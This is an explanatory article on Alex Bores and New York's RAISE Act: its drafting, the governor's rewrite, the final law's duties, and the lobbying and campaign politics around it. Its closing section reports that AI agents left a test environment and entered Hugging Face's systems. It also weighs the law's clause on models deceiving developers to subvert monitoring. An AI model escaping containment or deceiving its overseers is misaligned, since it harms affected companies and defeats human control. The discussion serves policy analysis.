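# Alex Bores, the RAISE Act, and the politics of frontier AI regulation

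## Who Alex Bores is and what he argues about AI

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), a state law on the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed a first version in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul would sign it only if it was rewritten. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan with AI regulation as his main issue and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026.

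The law applies to *frontier models*, which its final text defines as general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. It uses computation as a proxy for danger because nobody can say in advance what a new model will be able to do, but its developer knows how much computation it is buying, and more has generally meant a more capable model. A high threshold also exempts small firms. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores guessed that an early draft covered fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. One known gap in the measure is that a developer can train a cheap model on the output of an expensive one and get much of the same ability with far less computation. Bores had the Chinese lab DeepSeek in mind when he gave the early draft a separate clause for such copies.

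### Career

Bores earned a bachelor's degree in industrial relations and economics at Cornell and later a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech, specializing in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. He joined as a data scientist and came to lead much of its US government business. He says he left because Palantir renewed its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but his opponents in the primary attacked this explanation. He then worked at Merlon Intelligence, a start-up that made anti-money-laundering software, and at Promise, another start-up.

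Bores won his Assembly seat, the 73rd district on Manhattan's East Side, in November 2022 and took office on January 1, 2023. His second two-year term began in January 2025 and runs through the end of 2026, just as the RAISE Act comes into force.

### The risks he puts first

Bores sorts worries about AI by whether they concern harm or missed benefits, whether they are near or distant, and whether they apply to one use of AI or to the model itself. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most of his colleagues' bills deal with harms that are already here, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He aimed the RAISE Act at more distant harms because fewer legislators were paying attention to them.

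In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an op-ed from autumn 2025, Bores warns of engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks and loss of human control over autonomous systems. He cites an exercise in which, in under an hour, MIT students with no science background used chatbots to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. He also points to Hexstrike-AI, a tool for testing a company's own defenses. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it to attack real systems.

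A skeptic can answer that identifying a virus is a long way from making one, and that much of this information was already public. Bores had partly conceded this in the spring 2025 version of the bill. A model had to make a material difference to the person misusing it, so a developer would not have been liable for an overview that anyone could find on Google.

The op-ed gives no comparable example for loss of control, only the fact that the labs themselves acknowledge the possibility. Bores went further in a May 2026 interview with a panel of journalists, The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026). Asked for his probability of catastrophe, he declined to give a number but agreed that the risk of human extinction was at least in whole percentage points. He said the median AI researcher puts it at 10 percent and that this seemed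 reasonable to him. He named no survey, and answers to such polls shift with the wording of the question, so the 10 percent figure is less certain than it sounds. He did not endorse Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that anyone who builds superhuman AI will kill everybody; he found Yudkowsky's book interesting but disagreed with its calculations.

His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. He says the federal government should be acting on the chance of extinction if it is large enough to count in percentage points. This kind of reasoning can justify nearly any policy, because it weighs a small chance of an enormous loss. But he asks for little in the RAISE Act, mostly safety plans and incident reports, and that limits how far the reasoning goes in his case.

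### Jobs

Bores worries that AI will learn new jobs faster than workers can retrain for them. He accepts that AI may create more jobs than it destroys, as people say every past technological revolution has. But if AI systems pick up new skills every six months or every year, a displaced worker may finish retraining when AI can already do the new job. He expected this to affect private employers before government, starting where workers have neither a license nor a union. In spring 2025 he had no remedy to offer. He called universal basic income "part of the conversation" and planned to think about it once the RAISE Act was through.

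By April 2026 Bores had proposed an "AI dividend", which Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes as direct payments to Americans that would start if and when AI meaningfully displaces workers. Some of the money would go to training and to government oversight of AI. Funding would come partly from a tax on AI use, public equity stakes in frontier AI companies, and changes to the tax code that make AI a less attractive investment where it leads to less work. He compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. He takes the danger seriously because AI companies openly say they want to replace all human labor. Those statements are evidence of intent, though companies also say such things to investors.

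The economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* doubts that AI will cause mass job losses. She also points out that the people without jobs today outnumber most projections of how many AI will put out of work. That is a stronger objection to a scheme like this one, because it raises the question of why payments should wait for AI. Somebody would also have to decide whether AI or a recession caused the job losses. Bores would require large companies to report AI-related changes in their workforce, which would at least supply data. The insurance comparison addresses doubt about whether mass displacement will come, but it doesn't explain why a worker who loses a job for another reason should get less.

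Bores told The New York Editorial Board that Waymo's driverless taxis were not ready for New York. He had been riding in one in Los Angeles when a little rain made the fleet pull over, and he sat there for about ten minutes. One of the journalists, Ben Smith, objected that the service had run for years in several cities and that customers liked it. Bores replied that testing should continue, and raised the idea of keeping the requirement for a taxi medallion (the city's license to operate a cab) for a generation, so that drivers who put their savings into one aren't ruined all at once. A single ride is weak evidence for a city's transport policy. Bores was more candid about job displacement, saying that no place had worked out the answer.

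### Why promises are not enough

During the Biden administration, the leading AI companies voluntarily committed to most of what Bores wanted. He thinks this shows that the rules are manageable, but he argues in his op-ed that competition can wear voluntary commitments down. He gives the example of two imaginary companies. Company A tests a model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes A's customers. In the next round, A cuts its testing to three months, then to two, then to one. Bores says labs are already shortening their safety evaluations, and that a legal minimum would let a company test carefully without losing the market to less careful competitors.

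Bores cites cybersecurity regulation as his precedent. New York requires businesses that hold residents' data to take reasonable security measures and report breaches, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. When critics say regulation kills innovation and drives companies away, Bores answers that the state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. He gave a better reply on the podcast, where he pointed out that his draft applied to any qualifying developer that wanted access to the New York market, so a developer would gain nothing by moving its head office.

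Bores's own comments raise a harder objection. In the same podcast he said he did not expect the bill to change behavior, because no board wants its products to cause a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. That is consistent with his support for the bill only if its purpose is to stop companies from backsliding later. This is a respectable aim, but somebody has to notice the backsliding. Regulators can learn from data breaches because they happen often, but catastrophes are rare, so the state depends on what companies find in their own tests. Bores admitted that the companies would largely be grading their own homework, and his draft relied on an outside auditor to check it.

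### States before Congress

Bores has said that he agrees with only one criticism of the RAISE Act, which is that Albany is not the ideal place to regulate AI. His critics worry that fifty states will each write their own rules, and that developers will have to pay lawyers to reconcile them while Chinese competitors keep developing AI. The usual remedy is *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued for a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, alongside a draft bill.

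Congress can override New York by passing its own law. Until it does, Bores told The Cognitive Revolution, the fear of conflicting state laws was premature. No state had yet passed a law on frontier models, he said, and the legislators working on the subject in about six states were already in a group text. He had also copied another state's rule before, using California's unchanged for a law on who owns the inventions that tech workers make in their own time, and the industry backed him.

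Events have mostly supported him on this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as harmonized, even though OpenAI's president helps fund the campaign against Bores. However, harmonizing the laws meant giving up New York's original text, which the governor rewrote on California's model. His order of events also has support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if Congress preempts state law before federal testing methods and qualified assessors exist, the state rules will be gone with nothing working in their place.

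His position has shifted on what should happen once Congress acts. In 2025, speaking as a former tech worker, he stressed that one standard is much better than several. In May 2026 he still wanted most regulation to be federal, but said that states should in most cases be free to go further, which would do little for companies worried about facing fifty different sets of rules.

Bores also disagrees on this with Leading the Future, the *super PAC* network that opposed him in the primary. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Bores says the network's backers want no regulation at all. Its adviser Josh Vlasto told NOTUS, for *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, that it supports a national framework with "strong guardrails". Bores replies that he proposed a national framework himself,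 so they should have supported him, but he doesn't address whether states could still add to the framework.

### What he thinks AI is good for

Bores says a tenth of Americans want to undo AI, another tenth would "let it rip", and he belongs to the remaining 80 percent. The percentages are campaign rhetoric, but the middle position describes him well enough. He uses AI every day and hopes it will bring treatments for autoimmune diseases, better cyber defense and less drudgery. He also wants government to use far more of it. He once spent four hours on hold with a state agency, and thinks a chatbot could have helped him and freed the line for someone who needed a person.

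The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Bores what he would do if AI could cut a call center's staff by 90 percent and improve the service. Bores called the question largely academic because government has so many vacancies and so much undone work. He said staff could move to other tasks and the workforce could shrink as people left. Labenz doubted this would stay true for more than a year or two.

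### The platform and the bills

In February 2026 Bores turned these views into a program for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) and a blogger's summary, *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), give its eight parts:

- **Children:** age verification and parental consent for AI tools, safety requirements for chatbots, guidelines for schools.
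- **Personal data:** a national privacy law, and disclosure of what data companies collect and train on.
- **Deepfakes:** standards for tracing where an image came from, and penalties for malicious fakes.
- **Data centers:** no rate increases for residents, private money for the grid, faster approval for sites on green energy.
- **Work:** the AI dividend, retraining, and a ban on AI as sole decider in hiring and firing.
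- **Frontier models:** a national RAISE Act with independent safety testing.
- **Government capacity:** more technical staff, money for the federal office that tests AI models, and plans for catastrophes.
- **Competitiveness:** public research funding, export controls and common standards with allies.

Axios noted that Congress had failed for more than a decade to pass a privacy law. That is a fair reason to doubt the program, but it also supports his choice to go through Albany first.

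Bores had already tried to address deepfakes at the state level with a bill to encourage C2PA, an open industry standard that attaches a record of origin to an image or sound file. He was surprised when the industry pushed back against a standard it had developed itself. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a 'solvable problem'*, reports that Bores is confident in the method. A forger can leave the record out, so the method helps only once people expect genuine pictures to carry one.

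Bores's position on data centers is the hardest to follow. In late 2025 he told Quartz that new ones should come with conditions. In May 2026 he proposed giving federal permitting priority to AI companies that use mostly renewable power, pay for their own grid connections and add a premium to upgrade the wider grid. He called it a climate mistake to pass up the industry's money. Yet he also co-sponsored a state bill for a 12-month freeze on data center permits, which the legislature passed in early June, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. A pause to write the conditions is compatible with faster permits for companies that meet them. But a freeze in New York alone encourages companies to play states off against each other, which is the reason Bores gave in May for saying the job was too big for one state.

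Without waiting for the bill, Hochul signed an executive order on July 14 that bars large new data centers for up to a year. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) calls it the first statewide moratorium in the country. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. In early September, curbs on data centers, presumably this bill, still topped the list of bills awaiting her decision, according to Hughes (2026), *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

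A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that its sponsors agree to a *chapter amendment*, a follow-up bill that changes the new law early in the next session. In spring 2025, Bores promoted this as a way to keep the RAISE Act current if the technology changed between June and December. A year later, he was telling interviewers that the governor's edits had significantly watered down the act.

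Another bill he co-sponsored in the 2026 session would address the pandemic risk by requiring synthetic DNA orders to be screened for dangerous pathogens. A chatbot can supply instructions for building a virus, but the builder still needs the genetic material, and a supplier can catch them when they order it. The legislature had passed the bill by early June, but it still needed the governor's signature. The bill has a limitation that Bores complains about elsewhere, since buyers outside New York can order from suppliers outside New York.

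## The 2025 bill and how the governor had it rewritten

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after fierce industry opposition. Bores and Gounardes used some of the bill's ideas in the RAISE Act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the act mirrors parts of the vetoed bill while trying to spare start-ups and academic researchers. The New York bill also left out the "kill switch", SB 1047's requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down completely.

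Bores sent the leading AI companies a draft of the bill in autumn 2024 and another that December, according to Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He says some of them engaged with it in detail but venture capital groups in California did not. Those groups later spent the most freely against the bill.

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on March 27. New York calls each amended version of a bill a print. Print A reached the Assembly on May 16 and the Senate on June 3, and print B reached both on June 9. Both houses passed print B on June 12, the Senate by 58–1 and the Assembly by 119–22. No Assembly Democrat voted against it, and Assembly Republicans split 24–22 in favor. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Micah Lasher, who later beat Bores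 in the congressional primary, as the first co-sponsor.

### What the sponsors gave up before the vote

When he introduced the bill, Bores wrote that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Print A still contained all four requirements, but Print B kept only the safety plan and the disclosures.

The audit requirement was the bigger loss. Under print A, a developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish the signed report. Bores meant this to keep companies from judging their own work, and print B put nothing in its place. Within days of the vote, California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* pointed out.

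Print A also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a serious risk, even if the company wasn't breaking the law. Bores's office told MultiState that state labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of this. That may be right, but California, where most of the large developers are, kept whistleblower protections in its own law.

Several smaller edits also favored developers. Print A would have required a newcomer to write a safety plan before training its first big model, and would have barred developers from using contracts to push their liability onto customers. Print B dropped both provisions. Under print A, a developer was responsible for a criminal's act if its model had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Print B's test, described below, was much harder to meet.

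### What the bill required

Print B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output (*knowledge distillation*) if they cost over $5 million to train. It exempted universities' academic research.

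The bill addressed *critical harm*, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. During debate, Assembly member Blumencranz asked about a plane crash that killed 87 people. Bores conceded that any number is a choice, but said that ordinary liability law deals with harm after the fact and that his threshold only identified extreme cases for developers to plan for.

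Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to adopt a *safety and security protocol*. This document had to describe:

- reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm";
- cybersecurity measures against theft and misuse of the model;
- in detail, the tests for unreasonable risk, including whether the model could evade its developer's control.

The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish it, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and show the attorney general a nearly complete copy on request. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

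The strictest clause, a single sentence, banned a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer could have broken the law by deploying a model that passed all the company's own tests, if the tests were bad. Transformer described the clause more narrowly, as a ban on releasing a model that fails those tests.

Developers also had to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model), failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm.

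Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law.

### The case against it

Five days after the vote, the trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. Its policy director, Hedger (2025), objected in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that words like "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" give a developer no way of knowing whether it has complied. Many laws depend on the word "reasonable", which is the usual reply to this objection. Courts have had a long time to work out what the word requires of drivers, but they have never ruled on what it means for a frontier model, so the first developer in court would have been guessing with $10 million at stake.

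The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* takes this further, arguing that the legislature had left the attorney general to decide which risks were unreasonable. It gets several details of the bill wrong, including the number of people who must be seriously hurt before a harm counts as critical, which it gives as 100 million. Its main point is half right. The attorney general could have chosen whom to sue, but a judge would have decided what the law meant unless the company settled to avoid publicity.

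Hedger also complained that the bill punished developers for other people's crimes, comparing this to holding a carmaker responsible for a speeding driver. Print B largely addressed this complaint by counting a criminal's act against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the crime was a foreseeable result, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it. Carmakers are already liable for defects under a test much like this one.

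His free speech argument is harder to dismiss. In a 2024 case that NetChoice brought, the federal appeals court for California held that forcing companies to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites compels speech. A safety protocol also contains opinions about harm, though the ruling doesn't bind courts in New York. The same argument would threaten the California law that the industry later preferred.

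The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to legislative leaders on behalf of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and change. Because these developers cannot supervise what happens afterwards, the Alliance called the bill a likely "de facto ban" on large open models in New York. This is the most serious objection about research and innovation. The bill treated open and closed models alike, even though only a company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a mistake after release. Open developers have to get everything right beforehand, and someone who thinks these models could help kill a hundred people will say they should have to.

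The claims about start-ups are much weaker. Print B's $100 million threshold counted only the final training runs of frontier models, so a start-up that never trained one would never have reached it. But the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, told New Yorkers in *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY* that the threshold counted all of a company's research over its lifetime, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". Jack Clark of Anthropic, which has generally supported regulation, also worried about smaller companies. Gounardes told TechCrunch in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that this concern "misses the mark".

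Opponents had already won some of what they wanted. In May, nine signatories from trade groups and think tanks used the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) to attack yearly audits and fines tied to a company's computing budget. Both were gone by the vote. The signatories also said New York was making itself the national regulator. Print B applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, though that excludes very few models sold online.

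Bores's main reply was that the companies had already promised more. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised", he told Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In the Assembly debate he cited an opponent's memo that put the cost of compliance at one full-time employee. This was a single outside estimate, apparently from an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, but it's hard to reconcile with warnings that the industry would leave. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags. The comparison makes print B sound stricter than it was, since print B left safety testing to the developers.

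### Six months of lobbying

New York's legislature can hold a passed bill for months before sending it to the governor, and both sides used the time. Transformer found that by October the American Innovators Network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times. One lobbying contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI".

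Universities had a part in this as well. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) traced a late ad campaign to the AI Alliance, whose members include academic institutions. The campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Print B exempted academic research, so the universities had little to fear from it directly. Membership of the Alliance doesn't show that any particular university approved the ads.

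Polling showed that 84 percent of New Yorkers favored the bill, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 73 supportive letters among the 79 that legislators received. On December 12, a group of parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. But Bores had told The Cognitive Revolution in the spring that AI probably wouldn't come near the top of his constituents' concerns, and a governor takes little political risk in rewriting a popular bill if few people will base their votes on it.

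Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser on October 3 that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and backs Leading the Future, held a fundraiser too, as did the trade group Tech:NYC. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that some of his sources thought Hochul delayed acting on the bill so that she could collect from everyone. Her spokesperson said donations have no effect on her decisions.

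### The governor's offer

The legislature delivered the bill on December 9, which gave Hochul ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. The same day, she sent back a version that crossed out the entire text and replaced it, almost word for word, with the text of California's SB 53. Newsom had signed SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, in September. One source summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it," according to Lapowsky, who broke the story in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into…*.

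| | Bill as passed | Hochul's proposal | Deal of December 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy it | No ban | No ban |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
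| Distilled copies | Covered above $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |

One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between this offer and a veto. The big developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, so copying it in New York would mostly have added a second attorney general who could sue them. The sources also said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC, which preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. In public, though, Tech:NYC had asked for a bill closer to California's. The best argument for what Hochul did came from the group's head, Julie Samuels, who said matching laws would "help create a de facto national standard".

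Bores instead pointed to Leading the Future, which began running ads against him that same week. He took the ads as a warning to the governor that she might be next. One of Lapowsky's sources also thought the super PAC had scared her. Neither could know this, and the negotiations were private. SB 53 gave Hochul a way to sign an AI safety law without a fight with the industry, and that may have been reason enough.

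She signed the bill on December 19, on condition of a chapter amendment. In her approval memo, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". The industry had made the same complaint about vagueness. Dropping the deployment ban did remove the bill's vaguest clause, but two other changes did not make the bill clearer. The amendment cut the fines by 90 percent, though the original $10 million was already specific. It also based coverage on revenue instead of training costs, which exempts a company like Safe Superintelligence, a start-up thought to be training large models with nothing yet to sell.

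### What the sponsors saved

The sponsors got the governor to move from her first offer. They restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident that a company reasonably believes has happened, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Companies would have to explain in detail how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in the Californian text. The state would also get a new office to oversee developers.

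The 72-hour reporting deadline is weaker than it looks, because the deal also narrowed what counts as an incident. Under print B, a company had to report stolen model weights if the theft raised the risk of critical harm. Under the new wording, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the report may come too late to serve as a warning. Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that it had written the original clause to close this loophole.

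Bores called the signing "a major victory" that day. He told City & State that the deal had moved New York beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". His praise was reasonable given Hochul's first offer, but his later complaint that she had significantly watered down the bill he passed in June is more accurate. Gounardes claimed "the strongest law in the country" in December, but by January he said he hoped to come back and fix what the governor's office would not accept.

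Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* about a growing patchwork of state laws. The San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions borrowed from California matched the original text by about 95 percent.

Hochul had signed print B, which would have taken effect on March 19, 2026, if the legislature had not passed the amendment. The sponsors could have tried to keep that version by letting the amendment fail, but Bores and Gounardes introduced the rewrite themselves in early January. Gounardes's spokesman said that missing the deadline would mean the legislature was not doing its job. A sponsor who breaks such a deal with the governor can expect a veto the next time, and both men had other bills to pass.

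## What the law requires from January 2027

S8828, the rewrite that Bores and Gounardes introduced in January, is now chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals the whole 2025 bill and replaces it with a new article. The 2025 bill would have banned the release of a dangerous model, while the final law mostly requires companies to write down how they manage the danger, publish that document and follow it.

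### Who has to comply

The law applies to any *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 of their own computing operations. A start-up that modifies someone else's open model is not covered, however much computation went into the original.

Most of the serious duties fall only on a *large frontier developer*, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small lab therefore counts as large if a company above that threshold controls it. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in spring 2027 doesn't become large until January 2028.

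Like the 2025 bill, the law covers only models with some connection to New York and exempts academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, the computing consortium that the state's universities share.

The duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

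- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The 2025 bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or injuries, so the rewrite is stricter on this point. The rewrite excludes information anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and it doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

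### The published plan

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* and comply with it. In the framework, the company must explain in detail how it decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

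The law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. The careful company in Bores's example could still cut its testing from six months to three to keep up with a rival. It would have to publish the change and give a reason, which could simply be competition. Journalists and customers could then see the cut, but only if the original framework had specified six months. Companies have a motive to keep their promises vague, because they can be fined for breaking them.

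Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders were involved. The extra work should be modest, since the information can go into the model card that companies usually publish with a release.

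Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What the state gets to see

Large developers must give the state more information than they give the public. Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts, they must send it a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This may be the most useful duty in the law, because a company can use a powerful model for months before outsiders know about it.

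Frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

These reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasizes. From 2028 the state will publish a yearly report with anonymized totals. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model escaped control could help someone repeat the escape, and companies may be franker in private. But it means nobody outside government can tell whether the state acted on a warning. The exemption for the internal-use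 summaries seems to cite the wrong section. The drafters apparently kept the structure of California's clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces, after moving the duty to another section.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. A public company must name only holders of 50 percent or more, so many will have nobody to list. Large developers also share the cost of running the oversight office.

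### Enforcement

The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Bores had cited New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial firms as his precedent for regulating AI. A memo from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

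The office can write rules to implement the law, which is one of the main powers New York has that California lacks. It can also consider further reporting and publication requirements, for instance on what happens after an incident. The law's text does not appear to let it use this power to order a safety test or stop a release.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but can't be fined under this clause for failing to do so. The office itself can charge a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees owed.

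The 2025 bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The final law's penalty clause mentions only monetary penalties.

| | 2025 bill | Final law | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties |
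| Deployment ban | Yes, for unreasonable risk | No | No |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Regulator | Attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general sues |

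California's law is stronger in one respect, since it protects whistleblowers and New York's doesn't (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). This matters a good deal because New York's law relies on companies to report themselves, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has broken its framework.

### Would the Hugging Face incident have counted?

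In July 2026 a group of AI agents left an internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* attributes the intrusion to OpenAI models and describes it as inadvertent. The RAISE Act was not in force at the time and no court has interpreted it, so any account of how it would apply to the intrusion is only a reading of the text. Any such account also assumes that the agents ran on frontier models.

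The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Access to model weights.** Someone must gain unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, change them or take them, and death or bodily injury must result. Accounts of the July incident mention no injuries, so it would not count even if the agents had reached such weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The type of conduct fits, since this was a cyberattack apparently without human direction. The scale doesn't, because nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.
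- **Loss of control.** Agents that leave a test environment and enter another company's systems are out of control in any ordinary sense. But the law again requires death or bodily injury.
- **Deceiving the developer.** This is the only kind that needs no actual harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It must also do so outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior.

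The answer therefore depends on the clause about deception. A model that gets out of a test environment defeats a control, but it can do so without deceiving anyone. If the agents disguised what they were doing, the clause may apply. The company could reply that this happened during a test, but that defense would be weak if the test measured some other skill, because the exception covers only tests meant to elicit deception.

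The company would make this judgment first, using records that only it has. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that outside researchers who investigated the incident had limited access and only a few days. If the company decided there had been no deception, New York might hear of the incident only in a quarterly summary, and only if the company had assessed what the incident meant for catastrophic risk.

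The case for reporting would have been much stronger under the 2025 bill, because its broader definition of *safety incident* didn't require anyone to be hurt. The company could still have denied that the incident showed a higher risk of critical harm, since breaking into one firm's systems is far less serious than killing a hundred people. But critical harm included crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention, and this was a small example of such a crime. A cautious lawyer would probably have told the company to report within 72 hours.

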